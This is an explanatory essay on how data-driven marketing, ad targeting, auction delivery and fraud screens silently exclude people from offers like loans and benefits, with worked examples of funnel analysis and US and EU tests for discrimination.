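# Exclusion by data-driven sorting: how people are left out of offers they never see, and how to detect discrimination in it

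## How personal data sorts people out of offers

Social sorting means using personal data to place people in categories and treating those categories differently. Banks, retailers, employers and public agencies all do it, often to decide who hears about an offer. An offer here means any opportunity a person could take up if they knew about it, such as an advertised job, a loan, a discount or a public benefit. People left out usually receive nothing, not even a refusal, so they rarely find out. This matters far more when the offer is a low-interest loan and the people left out are mostly of one race than when it is a discount on music.

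*All That Glitters is Not Gold* (Danna and Gandy, 2002) shows how firms use data mining in marketing through two invented customers of the same bank, Bob and Alice. The bank runs its records on each of them through predictive models. The models predict that Bob has a high lifetime value (the profit the bank expects from him over the whole relationship) and some risk of leaving for a competitor, while Alice has a low lifetime value and is likely to stay. So the bank offers Bob an interest-bearing account and a reduced loan rate. Alice hears of neither offer. She gets a notice that the fee for using a teller will rise, along with an assurance that the bank values her as a customer.

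Suppose that Alice has the same income and repayment record as Bob, and that the bank would approve either of them for the cheaper loan. Bob takes it, but Alice does not know that the rate exists, so she pays more elsewhere or goes without a loan.

Something close to this has turned up in real post. Firestone (2014), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Credit Card Marketing*, found that Black consumers in the United States were about 27% less likely than others to receive credit card offers, even after controls for credit history, household income and local economic conditions. For Hispanic consumers the gap was 17%. The data, according to Firestone's 2011 working paper, were the mail that a sample of households received from five large lenders between August 2009 and October 2010. An earlier study by Song Han and co-authors, which the law review article *Advertising Injustices* summarises, put white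 consumers almost three percentage points ahead of otherwise identical nonwhite consumers. (The first figures are relative and the last is in percentage points, so they need not conflict.)

These findings are old, and they concern mailed offers, not online advertisements. Firestone could also control only for what was in the data, so a lender might have relied on some legitimate fact that was missing from it. But unlike most work on credit, the study covers offers alone. Figures on who holds a credit card reflect both the lender's choice to offer and the household's choice to borrow.

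### Where the idea came from

Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, described this kind of treatment in *The Panoptic Sort* in 1993. He focused on private corporations at a time when most people who worried about surveillance worried about the state. The title refers to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison with cells arranged around a central watchtower, which Michel Foucault later used as a metaphor for modern society. In an Annenberg School for Communication interview marking the book's second edition in 2021, Gandy defines surveillance as gathering data and turning it into a means of influencing or controlling other people. The threat often reaches people as members of groups that an algorithm has put together, and they are largely unaware of these groups. Gandy adds that when political campaigns run experiments to find the best message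 for each segment, they also identify the people who are hard to persuade, and then pass them over. This also applies to commerce.

The sociologist David Lyon made "social sorting" a key term in the study of surveillance. In *Surveillance as Social Sorting*, Lyon (2003) calls the computer codes that classify people "invisible doors" that let some people reach an opportunity and keep others out. In one of his examples, the Canadian marketing firm Compusearch divided the country's neighbourhoods into groups ranging from "Urban Elite" to "Rural Downscale". Marketers linked such groups to postal codes. They gave the groups they considered valuable special deals and good after-sales service, and gave everyone else less information and worse service.

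People have always sorted one another, and Lyon (2007) grants that the habit is perhaps inevitable, but machines now do it routinely, by criteria the public can no longer make out. Lyon does not think anybody conspired to bring this about. *Surveillance* (Lyon, 2022) places the change in a longer history. Surveillance first meant watching people in person, as a foreman or constable does. Once organisations could build an image of a person from records, they could treat that person as a member of a category without seeing them.

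Danna and Gandy explained the commercial reasoning behind this sorting. Marketing had long aimed to win more customers, but by the late 1990s its theorists were urging firms to earn more from their best ones, on the maxim that 80% of profit comes from 20% of customers. Two of them, Don Peppers and Martha Rogers, recommended three tiers: Most Valuable Customers, Most Growable Customers and Below-Zeros. A firm focuses on the first two tiers and gives customers in the third reasons to leave.

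Danna and Gandy cite the Royal Bank of Canada as an example of such "firing". The bank moved more than 60% of its pay-per-service customers into flat-fee packages, which tend to keep people loyal, and Danna and Gandy conclude that it did not mind losing the rest. That may be too harsh, since some of the remaining customers may have turned the package down. Much of the article's other evidence comes from the trade press and the websites of forty software vendors, so it is better evidence of what firms hoped to do with the tools than of what happened to customers.

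Danna and Gandy's article explains how only one of two equally safe borrowers can end up receiving an offer. It cites a 1999 article by T. Lambert in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, which observed that lenders choosing whom to solicit had come to define risk "as the failure to be significantly profitable", where it had once meant default. Someone who repays on time and never incurs a fee can be a safe borrower but bring in little profit. Danna and Gandy write that a firm may use its prices to encourage such people to leave, or may never send them an offer. They call the second practice "weblining", a journalist's term based on redlining, the older practice of withholding credit from whole neighbourhoods.

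### What the firm knows and the person does not

A profile is the set of recorded and inferred facts that a system uses to classify a person. A firm combines data from its call centres, tills, product registrations and website, often adds data it has bought, and uses software to find clusters of similar customers. It then matches each new visitor to a cluster and chooses content to suit that cluster.

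Much of the bought data comes from data brokers, companies that collect information about people and sell it. *Secret Consumer Scores and Segmentations* (Schmitz, 2014) draws on a study of the largest brokers that the US Federal Trade Commission published that year. One broker held records of 1.4 billion consumer transactions, and another had 3,000 data segments for nearly every consumer in the country. Some segments were harmless, such as lists of dog owners for pet shops. Others, with names like "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers", combined low income with Latino or African-American descent.

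Brokers also sell consumer scores, single ratings of how much a person is likely to be worth to a company. According to Schmitz, companies have used them to choose between pitching a platinum card and a plain one, and to route a caller to an attentive agent or to an overflow call centre. A person can inspect and dispute a credit report under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, but that law covers data used to decide on credit, insurance or employment. Companies say they use the other scores for marketing, so most of these fall outside the act. Firms also guard the scores as trade secrets.

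Only the firm knows the customer's profile and which offers it makes, to whom and on what terms, so the customer cannot tell a good deal from a poor one or a mistake from a judgement. Danna and Gandy invent another customer, Carol, a middle-aged divorcee whose path through an electronics site resembles that of earlier visitors whom the firm had labelled young mothers. The site offers her cheap educational software. She wants time-management software, does not find it, and leaves a bit frustrated, unaware that the site has classified her. Such errors are normal. Danna and Gandy quote two data-mining specialists who concede that predictions are nearly always wrong "at the level of individual consumers" but are still profitable, because a slightly better average is enough to raise sales.

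Economists argue that an informed minority protects ignorant customers, because firms compete for the people who shop around and give everybody else the same good terms. Schmitz answers that few consumers inform themselves or contest anything, and that those who get better deals have little reason to tell others. Sorting weakens the argument further, because a firm that can recognise the people who shop around can give the good terms to them alone.

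### Why a missing offer differs from a refusal

A refusal leaves evidence. A loan applicant knows that she applied and was turned down, and in the United States the lender must notify her and either give its reasons or tell her how to get them. The lender also has files on the people it approved, so an investigator can look for a comparator, a similar applicant of another race or sex who was treated better. The applicant can also complain, and much enforcement of discrimination law begins with a complaint.

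Alice never applied, so the bank's lending records do not include her. She has no letter, and she does not know Bob or what the bank offered him. No lender may forbid her to apply, as Danna and Gandy note, but people seldom apply for loans they have not heard of. Lending records can also mislead, because a lender that advertised only to white customers might have the same approval rate for white applicants as for the few Black applicants who found it on their own.

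In *Risks of Discrimination through the Use of Algorithms*, a study for Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, Orwat finds that when each person gets a customised offer, those affected struggle to notice that others get something different, let alone make the comparison needed to prove discrimination. Orwat concludes that representative bodies should act on their behalf. Many data protection laws instead rely on individuals to ask what a company holds about them. In *Oscar Gandy Interview*, Gandy tells Solove that this burden is unfair and falls hardest on those with the least knowledge and fewest resources.

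US credit law shows how easily a statute written to protect applicants can miss people who never receive an offer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate against an "applicant". In 1975 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the detailed rules, also banned lenders from discouraging people from applying, because it thought people needed protection from discrimination before they applied. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reads that ban broadly. Its press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), says the ban had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities.

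In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed the ban on discouraging credit applicants. Under its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a lender breaks the ban only by making a statement that would lead a reasonable person to expect refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. Advertisements that encourage one group to apply do not count as discouraging everyone else. People who never see an advertisement have received no statement, so they have little basis for a complaint under this provision.

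In its analysis of rural areas, the Bureau acknowledges that some consumers in protected groups may miss advertising for products that would have benefited them, while others may see more advertisements and products because lenders can target more freely. It calls the net effect ambiguous, since housing law and state laws still apply. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in court. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

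### Discrimination and proxies

Most sorting is lawful, but the law forbids unequal treatment based on certain traits, called protected characteristics. For credit in the United States, these include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. For Germany, Orwat lists age, gender, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and disability, and neither list includes low lifetime value.

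Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race. Lyon cites a report that the data broker Acxiom matched names against demographic data and marked people "B" for Black or "J" for Jewish. If a bank used the "B" to remove customers from the mailing list for a cheap loan, it would be discriminating directly.

Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Kozmo.com, a home delivery service that closed in 2001, did not serve predominantly African-American neighbourhoods in Washington and New York, though it had distribution centres in some of them. Its executives said that they had drawn the service area by local internet use. On that account, the rule did not use race, and whether it was indirect discrimination depends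 on whether internet use was an adequate justification. Danna and Gandy cite journalists who looked at more cities and suspected a pattern of discrimination. Statutes differ in how they treat such rules. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact.

The link between the two is the proxy, a permitted piece of data that stands in for a protected characteristic. Orwat explains why proxies arise without anyone wanting them. A lender cannot observe whether a stranger will repay, so it relies on information it can observe, such as an address, which often correlates with race or age. For example, the description of one of the Canadian clusters, "Big City Stress", mentioned both a very low average income and an "ethnic" presence.

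A proxy can also exclude people who do not have the trait it stands in for. In *Cherry v Amoco Oil*, a US case of 1980, a petrol company refused a credit card to a white woman who lived in a mostly Black neighbourhood. Her zip code had the lowest of the company's five ratings. She lost because she could not show that racial hostility motivated the refusal. Unlike people who never see an offer, she had a refusal to challenge in court.

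### When sorting becomes a question of fairness

There is a good case for sorting in most offers. Dog owners get advertisements for dog food and other people do not. Firms waste less on marketing and can, in theory, pass on the saving. People who have long paid their bills get some reward for it. Sorting can also replace worse ways of choosing. According to the CFPB's commentary, credit scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, which a loan officer with wide discretion may not. That objectivity helps prevent direct discrimination, but not discrimination through proxies, because an objective formula can apply the same proxy to everyone.

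Danna and Gandy tie the harm of being left out to the kind of goods and to the people who go without them. A wrong guess about a customer matters far more for a mortgage than for software. The harm also grows when the same people lose out repeatedly. Schmitz argues that consumers with more education, higher incomes and better addresses tend to have better scores and so get better offers, while the people who pay more as a result have less money to improve their own scores. Both problems can arise without the use of a protected characteristic, so some sorting can be unfair and still lawful.

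Danna and Gandy suggest asking, on both sides of that line, whether the firm could let the public see what it is doing. They report that many firms had to apologise after the press described their routine practices. Main Street Bank could tell Alice without embarrassment that it sent her no dog food advertisement because she has no dog. It would find it much harder to tell her that she qualifies for a cheaper loan, which it didn't mention because it expects to earn too little from her.

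## Find the stages at which people drop out

When people never see an offer, there is no refusal to examine, so an investigator has to start with everyone who would qualify and count who is left after each stage on the way to getting the service. For most offers, five stages are enough: the person is in the data, the provider includes them in the audience, they see the offer, they apply, and the provider approves them.

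In this invented example, a bank has a cheap loan, and everyone in two groups of 10,000 people would qualify for it. Each rate is a share of the people left after the previous stage.

| Stage | Group A rate | Group A left | Group B rate | Group B left | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would qualify | | 10,000 | | 10,000 | |
| Present in the data | 95% | 9,500 | 80% | 8,000 | 0.84 |
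| Placed in the audience | 60% | 5,700 | 50% | 4,000 | 0.83 |
| Shown the offer | 40% | 2,280 | 25% | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Applies | 10% | 228 | 10% | 100 | 1.00 |
| Approved | 50% | 114 | 50% | 50 | 1.00 |

Group B ends up with 50 loans and group A with 114, a ratio of 0.44. The bank approves exactly half the applicants from each group, so the whole gap arises before anyone applies, and a check on approvals alone would miss it.

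Among those who saw the offer, one in ten people in each group applied. But a smaller share of group B saw it, so only 1% of the whole group applied, compared with about 2.3% of group A. Counting only applications could also mislead the bank into concluding that group B is less interested in borrowing.

The table also shows that fixing who sees the offer would help most. Raising group B's rate to group A's at that stage alone would give 80 loans, compared with 60 if the bank fixed only the audience and 59 if it fixed only its data. These figures assume that the newly reached people would apply as often as the rest. That is probably too optimistic, because advertising platforms tend to start with the people most likely to respond.

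The number of people who qualify for an offer is the hardest to get. It has to come from outside the firm, because the firm's records omit the people lost at the first stage. GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food benefits, estimated the number eligible from the population below the poverty line. A state agency that advertised help for small businesses compared its audience with the state's population. Neither count matches the qualified group exactly, and an error here carries through every later stage.

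The investigator should also count people rather than events. Impressions count how often an advertisement was shown, and reach counts how many different people saw it. A thousand impressions may mean a thousand people who saw it once, or 250 who saw it four times. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that a platform can balance impressions between groups by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same users.

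### Getting into the audience

Some people drop out before anyone makes a choice about them, because they have no account on the platform or there is too little data about them for the firm to match. The first deliberate step is ad targeting, in which the advertiser chooses who may be shown an ad. On Facebook and Instagram, advertisers can pick an audience by age, place or interest. They can also build a "Custom Audience" from their own records, which according to Meta, the owner of both platforms, may include customer lists, visits to a website or app, and activity on Facebook. For a customer list, the advertiser uploads names, e-mail addresses or phone numbers, Facebook looks for matching accounts, and the advertiser includes or excludes the people Facebook finds.

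Exclusion lists have sensible uses. A bank with a welcome bonus for new customers has no reason to advertise it to existing customers. But the same step can also remove people the bank expects to earn little from, or people who share a trait that acts as a proxy for race. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, were able to run housing advertisements that excluded users by "ethnic affinity" (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, *Discrimination through optimization*, 2019).

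To build a lookalike audience, an advertiser supplies a source list of at least 100 people, and the platform finds the other people in a chosen country who most resemble them. Meta's *Lookalike Audiences*, a guide for developers updated in June 2026, describes a tool that lets the advertiser choose anything from the closest 1% to the closest 20%. TikTok's *About lookalike audiences* describes a similar tool with narrow, balanced and broad sizes. Meta's advertisers can also exclude a lookalike audience, so a shop could upload a list of its least profitable customers and keep a discount from the people who most resemble them. People who had never dealt with the shop would miss the offer because of what other people had spent there.

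The tool can copy the make-up of the source list without using a group label. Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women follow motor racing pages, and a firm's existing customers are nearly all racing fans. If the platform picks the 700 people who follow those pages, 86% of the new audience will be men, even though the platform did not use gender to choose them.

*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) measured how much removing profile fields such as age and gender reduces skew in an advertising audience. To settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook had agreed that year to offer a modified lookalike tool for housing, credit and employment advertisements. The modified tool ignored age, gender, zip code and several other profile fields. From a source list made up only of women, the ordinary tool produced an audience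 that was 96.1% women, and the modified tool produced one that was 91.2% women. The researchers then posed as an employer looking for people like its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees. The modified tool returned an audience that leaned heavily towards men aged 25 to 34. Even a well-built model can produce such skew without the removed fields, because it has thousands of other facts about each person.

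Meta has since barred lookalikes for these advertisements. The May 2026 version of its *Special Ad Categories* also bars advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products in the United States, Canada and Europe from choosing a gender, targeting zip codes, or excluding places or interests. They generally cannot narrow the age range either, though credit advertisers in Europe may. They can still use some customer lists. These rules do not cover other offers, such as a grocery discount. So a lopsided audience for a discount may well come from the advertiser's choices, while for a job advertisement on Meta the platform's own choices become a more likely cause.

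### How an auction decides who sees an offer

Ad delivery is the platform's choice of who, among those targeted, is actually shown the advertisement. Limits on targeting leave this choice untouched, and simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) led to the conclusion that such limits are not enough to prevent bias. Each time a user could see an advertisement, the platform holds an auction among all those whose audience includes that user. Imana and colleagues give Meta's formula:

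total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The highest total value wins. The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or apply. The quality score rates the advertisement, using evidence such as how many people hide it. Instagram tells its users that the highest bid doesn't always win. The advertiser usually sets a budget and Meta bids on its behalf, so Meta's models determine all three terms and the advertiser does not see them.

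Bob and Alice, the two bank customers from earlier, would both qualify for the loan. Bob has clicked on financial advertisements before and Alice has not, so the platform estimates his chance of applying at 6% and hers at 4%. The bank bids 5 dollars per application for either of them. It competes in the auction with a shoe shop that bids 2.50 dollars per click and has a predicted click rate of 10% for both. Each advertisement has a quality score of 0.05.

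| Viewer | Loan advertisement | Shoe advertisement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 5.00 × 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 2.50 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30 | Loan |
| Alice | 5.00 × 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 2.50 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30 | Shoes |

The bank doesn't specify a group, and the formula includes neither a person's group nor whether they would qualify. Against this rival, the loan advertisement wins whenever its predicted rate is above 5%. If 40% of the people targeted in group A and 25% of those in group B have predictions above 5%, one auction per person produces the rates of 40% and 25% in the first table. A modest difference in predictions becomes a large difference in who hears of the loan, because each auction shows only the winning advertisement.

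The result is skew, a difference between the make-up of the people shown an advertisement and that of the people who should have been able to see it. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three core causes: predicted relevance, competition and baseline engagement rates. Predicted relevance and baseline engagement are easy to confuse because both work through the estimated action rate. When baseline engagement differs, the groups really do respond at different rates, so even a perfectly accurate model would favour one of them, whereas a model's predictions of relevance may rely on a stereotype. Ali and colleagues found that advertisements with different pictures reached different audiences from the start of a run, before viewers could react, which suggests that the platform's own analysis of the picture affected who saw them.

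Platforms have a real argument against being forced to deliver ads equally. Where groups respond at different rates, equal delivery makes the system perform worse even if its predictions are perfect, a point Corpus and Koenecke report from *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024). But performance here means clicks and applications. For shoes, that is also close to what viewers want. For a loan, a low response rate may only mean that people like Alice have rarely seen such offers and so have had little chance to respond.

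### When one group costs more to reach

Skew can arise even if the platform predicts the same response from everybody. Suppose that Alice's predicted rate is also 6%, so the loan advertisement scores 0.35 for both her and Bob. A cosmetics firm then bids 3.50 dollars to reach women only, with a predicted rate of 10% and the same quality score. It scores 0.40 and takes Alice's slot. The bank would have to bid more than 5.83 dollars to win the slot, about 17% above its bid for Bob. If the bank has a fixed budget and asks for as many applications as possible, the platform will spend the money on Bob.

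In *Technological Innovation and Discrimination in Household Finance*, Morse and Pence (2020) attribute the higher price of advertising to women to the fact that women control more household spending and more often buy after viewing an advertisement. Retailers therefore outbid advertisers of science and engineering jobs for slots that reach women. When Ali and colleagues ran identical advertisements at different budgets, the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest.

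The same problem affects public benefits. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) compared GetCalFresh's English and Spanish advertising campaigns on Google in San Diego County. A Spanish-language campaign cost 1.4 to 3.8 times as much per application, depending on the bidding method. Under the default allocation, Spanish speakers made up about 7% of applications, though 23% of people in poverty there mainly spoke Spanish. The service had roughly 400 dollars a day. Spending it all on English advertisements would bring in about 36 applications from English speakers and 3 from Spanish speakers, while spending it all on Spanish advertisements would bring in about 7 from English speakers and 13 from Spanish speakers. An agency that wants the most applications for its money will therefore leave many Spanish speakers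 out. The researchers suggest that Spanish campaigns cost more because fewer people search for these terms in Spanish, but without access to Google's internal data they could not rule out a fault in its quality scores.

Routine campaign settings can also change who sees an advertisement. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) warns about automatic placement, which lets Meta decide whether an advertisement appears on, for example, Facebook or Instagram. An investigator should therefore record a campaign's budget, objective and placement along with its audience.

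### Ranked lists

Job sites, property portals and loan comparison pages often rank ordinary entries by a score instead of an auction, and most people look only at the top. Sometimes the entries are people. *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* notes that recommender systems influence which recruiters see a résumé. Suppose a recruiter opens one page of ten candidates. Ten qualified people from group A each have a predicted reply rate of 5.1%, and ten equally qualified people from group B each have 5.0%. Sorting by that rate fills the page with group A. Real scores overlap more, so the split is seldom so complete, but a candidate on the second page can miss out on the job without anyone deciding against them.

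### Screens that turn away honest customers

Fraud and money-laundering checks can remove people at almost any stage. A firm may drop a flagged person from its mailing list, block them when they open an account, or stop their application before anyone looks at it. Every such check lets some offenders through (false negatives) and shuts out some honest people (false positives).

The firm decides how strict to be based on how much each kind of error costs it. If an honest customer brings in 50 dollars of profit and a fraudulent one costs 5,000 dollars in losses and fines, the firm gains by blocking anyone whose chance of fraud is above about 1%. Of every hundred people right at that line, 99 are honest, and the firm's calculation doesn't include what they lose by going without a bank account.

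Obidzinski and Verdier (2026), in *Regulation of Selection Technologies*, analyse this choice for a monopoly and find that the firm excludes an inefficient share of compliant customers. They note that supervisors often punish firms for serving offenders but more rarely for excluding compliant customers, and that heavier penalties for missed offenders can leave compliant customers worse off. Their model is theoretical, so it doesn't estimate how many people lose out, but the paper cites reports of charities that struggle to open or keep accounts because banks prefer to avoid the risk. Exclusion will affect one group more than others if warning signs, such as a recent address or a short banking history, are more common in that group.

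These losses are easy to miss in approval figures. An identity check might stop 20 of group B's 100 loan applicants. If the bank records those files as "incomplete" and approves 40 of the remaining 80, its approval rate for group B is still 50%.

Paperwork can exclude people just as a fraud screen can. In SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income people buy food, some recipients must meet a work requirement. According to *Screening Out the Needy* (2026), some of them may find it effectively impossible to meet the requirement or document that they do, so their leaving doesn't show that they didn't need the benefit. *Mind the Gap* (2023) links losses in the same programme to interviews, scheduling, childcare and transport, and finds that text reminders can help only to a limited extent. For a public benefit, it therefore makes sense to split "applies" into starting the form, sending the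 documents and completing the interview.

### Signs that point to each stage

| Where people drop out | What the investigator would see |
|---|---|
| Present in the data | The group's share of the records is well below its share of qualified people in an outside count, or many names on an uploaded list match no account. |
| Placed in the audience | The records are balanced but the chosen audience is not. The campaign has an exclusion list, a narrow area or a lookalike built from a lopsided customer list. |
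| Shown the offer | The audience is balanced but reach is not, and the gap moves when the budget, picture or placement changes. In a ranked list, the group's entries sit below the first page. |
| Applies | Both groups see the offer at similar rates, but one starts fewer applications or abandons more of them at a particular step, such as an interview. |
| Approved | Completed applications fail more often in one group, or more of its files end as "incomplete" or "unable to verify". |

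Two comparisons help to separate the causes of a gap that arises in delivery. If a larger budget narrows the gap, competition from other advertisers is probably part of the cause. If two different advertisements run at the same time with the same budget and audience but reach different people, competition cannot be the whole explanation, because both faced the same competitors. The remaining cause is the platform's prediction of who will respond. To judge whether that prediction is accurate or exaggerated, the investigator needs response rates for each group, which exist only for people who saw the advertisement.

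## Decide what would count as discrimination

Finding where people drop out does not show whether anyone discriminated against them. A court will want to know who the groups are, what caused the gap and what reason the firm had. So an investigator should write down five choices before measuring anything: which offer to study, which groups to compare, which population to use as the baseline, which measure to calculate and which justifications to accept. Any of these choices can reverse the result, and an investigator who makes them after seeing the results may be tempted to pick whatever gives the expected answer.

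The offer should be defined by its terms. If a bank advertises a cheap loan to Bob and an expensive one to Alice, a count of loan advertisements will show no gap between them. Rouzer cites a finding that Black women were 256% more likely than white men to receive subprime loans, which usually cost more. A count of all loans would not reveal this disparity.

Testing one trait at a time can miss a gap between groups. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 US enforcement actions over algorithms. In one, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, alleged that recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The difference between the sexes was concentrated among applicants in their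 late fifties, so comparing all women with all men would have diluted it.

### Three measures of one gap

Suppose that a bank mails a loan offer to 700 of its 2,000 customers, half of whom belong to group A and half to group B. Three simple measures describe the gap:

difference in rates = A's rate − B's rate

ratio of rates = B's rate ÷ A's rate

demographic disparity = B's share of the people left out − B's share of the people offered the loan

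The bank mailed half of its customers who earn 40,000 dollars or more, and a fifth of the others.

| | All customers | Earning 40,000 dollars or more | Earning less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A offered the loan | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 350 of 700 (50%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Group B offered the loan | 290 of 1,000 (29%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Difference in rates | 12 points | 0 | 0 |
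| Ratio of rates | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B's share of people left out | 54.6% | 30% | 70% |
| B's share of people offered the loan | 41.4% | 30% | 70% |
| Demographic disparity | 13.2 points | 0 | 0 |

Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a substantial difference, so the bank's 0.71 would call for a closer look. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring, and as Chien and colleagues point out, the EEOC itself calls it "merely a rule of thumb". If the investigator instead compares the rates at which people were left out, 59% and 71%, the ratio is 0.83 and the bank passes. The ratio can also be unreliable in a small sample. If the bank mailed 4 of 10 people in group A and 3 of 10 in group B, the ratio would be 0.75, but one more letter to group B would close the gap.

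The EU has no fixed threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), its Court of Justice considered a rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet, a ratio of 0.89. The court doubted that this gap was enough on its face, but added that a smaller one could count if it persisted over a long period.

Conditional demographic disparity repeats the third calculation within subgroups of similar people and averages the results:

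conditional demographic disparity = sum of (subgroup's size × subgroup's disparity) ÷ total number of people

In this example, the measure is (1,000 × 0 + 1,000 × 0) ÷ 2,000, or zero. The raw gap disappears because it came from group B having more low earners, and the bank treated people in the same income band alike. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the measure in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They argued that it fits EU case law because it counts both the people who gain and the people who lose. They offered it as a common starting point for judges, who would still have to decide whether a gap is unlawful.

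Conditioning on income can also expose a gap when the raw rates are equal. Suppose the bank offers the loan to 32% of each group, but most of group B's customers are high earners and most of group A's are not. It could be mailing the offer to 60% of A's high earners and 40% of B's, and to 20% of A's low earners and 13% of B's.

### When conditioning hides the problem

Income explains the gap in the table but doesn't by itself justify it. If low earners would default on this loan more often, the bank has a good reason to use income. If they would repay just as reliably but bring in less profit, the bank is withholding the offer from safe borrowers, and controlling for income hides this.

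The measure does not show whether a variable is a good one to condition on. If the bank had sorted its customers by its own ratings of their zip codes, as the petrol company did in *Cherry v Amoco Oil*, every number in the table could stay the same, with well-rated zip codes in one column and badly rated ones in the other. The conditional disparity would again be zero. But the ratings shut people out, and conditioning on them compares those people only with others whose zip codes the bank had also rated badly.

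Segregation makes this worse. If every zip code contained only one group, the measured disparity within each would be zero, because B's share would be the same, either 0% or 100%, among the people left out and the people offered the loan. The bank could mail the offer to half of the residents in A's zip codes and one in twenty in B's, and the measured disparity would still be zero.

It is safer to condition on facts that affect whether someone qualifies for the offer or could use it, and that the firm didn't create. Past clicks on financial advertisements fail both tests, since people can only click on what a platform has shown them. Facts shaped by other people's decisions are harder to judge. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of male and 35% of female applicants for graduate study, but most of the gap vanished once researchers compared applicants to the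 same department, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people. That largely clears the admissions committees, but it doesn't explain why women applied more often where places were scarce. An investigator should publish the raw and conditional figures together and justify each variable used.

### Which population should the audience match?

To measure skew, an investigator has to decide who should have been able to see the advertisement, and platforms, advertisers and researchers disagree about that.

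Suppose an employer advertises for lorry drivers to all 100,000 adults in a region who have an account on a platform. Half of them are women. The licence needed for the job is held by 10,000 of them, including 3,000 women, and 50,000 use the platform during the campaign, including 20,000 women. The advertisement reaches 4,000 women and 6,000 men. To compare this audience with any baseline, the investigator can calculate

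relative reach = (women ÷ men among people shown the advertisement) ÷ (women ÷ men in the baseline)

| Baseline | Women | Men | Women's relative reach | Verdict by the four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone qualified | 3,000 | 7,000 | 1.56 | Men lose out |
| Everyone targeted | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.67 | Women lose out |
| Everyone active | 20,000 | 30,000 | 1.00 | No skew |

The first row is misleading because most people who saw the advertisement had no licence. If the platform showed it without regard to licences, it reached 8% of the qualified women (240 people) and 12% of the qualified men (840 people). Qualified women were then two-thirds as likely as qualified men to see it, which reverses the first row's result and agrees with the second row's. A fair test has to compare the qualified people who saw the advertisement with all qualified people, and platforms rarely release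 the data on viewers that this requires.

Platforms can reasonably argue for the third baseline, since they can't show an advertisement to someone who isn't on the platform, but the result depends on the length of the window. Someone who logs in every ten days may miss a one-week campaign but be active during a one-month one, so the advertiser could reach more women by running the campaign for longer. Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements counts people who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement in the previous 30 days.

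Using everyone targeted as the baseline holds the advertiser's choices fixed, so it is useful for judging the platform but not the advertiser. If an employer excluded all women from the audience, the baseline would be all men, and showing the ad only to men would match it exactly.

The baseline should therefore be the population just before the decision being judged. For the platform's delivery, this is the people targeted, or those of them who were active over a reasonable period. For the whole campaign, it is everyone who would qualify, including people with no account. US courts usually compare an employer's hires with the qualified people in the local labour market. The platform's delivery can pass its test even when the campaign as a whole fails.

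### The legal test in the European Union

Under the EU's Race Equality Directive (2000), a firm discriminates directly if it treats someone worse on grounds of racial or ethnic origin than it treats, has treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation. The words "would treat" matter to people who never saw an offer, because they don't have to find someone who was treated better. They can argue about how the firm would have treated a similar person from another group. They don't have to prove a hostile motive either, and the firm generally cannot defend the treatment as good for business. The directives on sex and age allow more exceptions.

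Suppose a bank mails offers for its cheap loan only to customers whose predicted lifetime value exceeds a threshold. Analyzing whether this is indirect discrimination takes three steps.

1. The claimant identifies a rule that looks neutral, here the threshold.
2. She shows that it puts people of her group at a particular disadvantage compared with others. Statistics such as those above are the usual evidence, though a court may accept other evidence.
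3. The bank must then show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Saving money on postage may be a legitimate aim. But if the bank could e-mail every eligible customer at almost no cost, the threshold is probably not necessary.

The person who complains does not have to belong to the disadvantaged group. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice let a shopkeeper who was not Roma use the directive to challenge a practice that an electricity company applied in a mostly Roma district. The white applicant in *Cherry* was in a similar position but lost.

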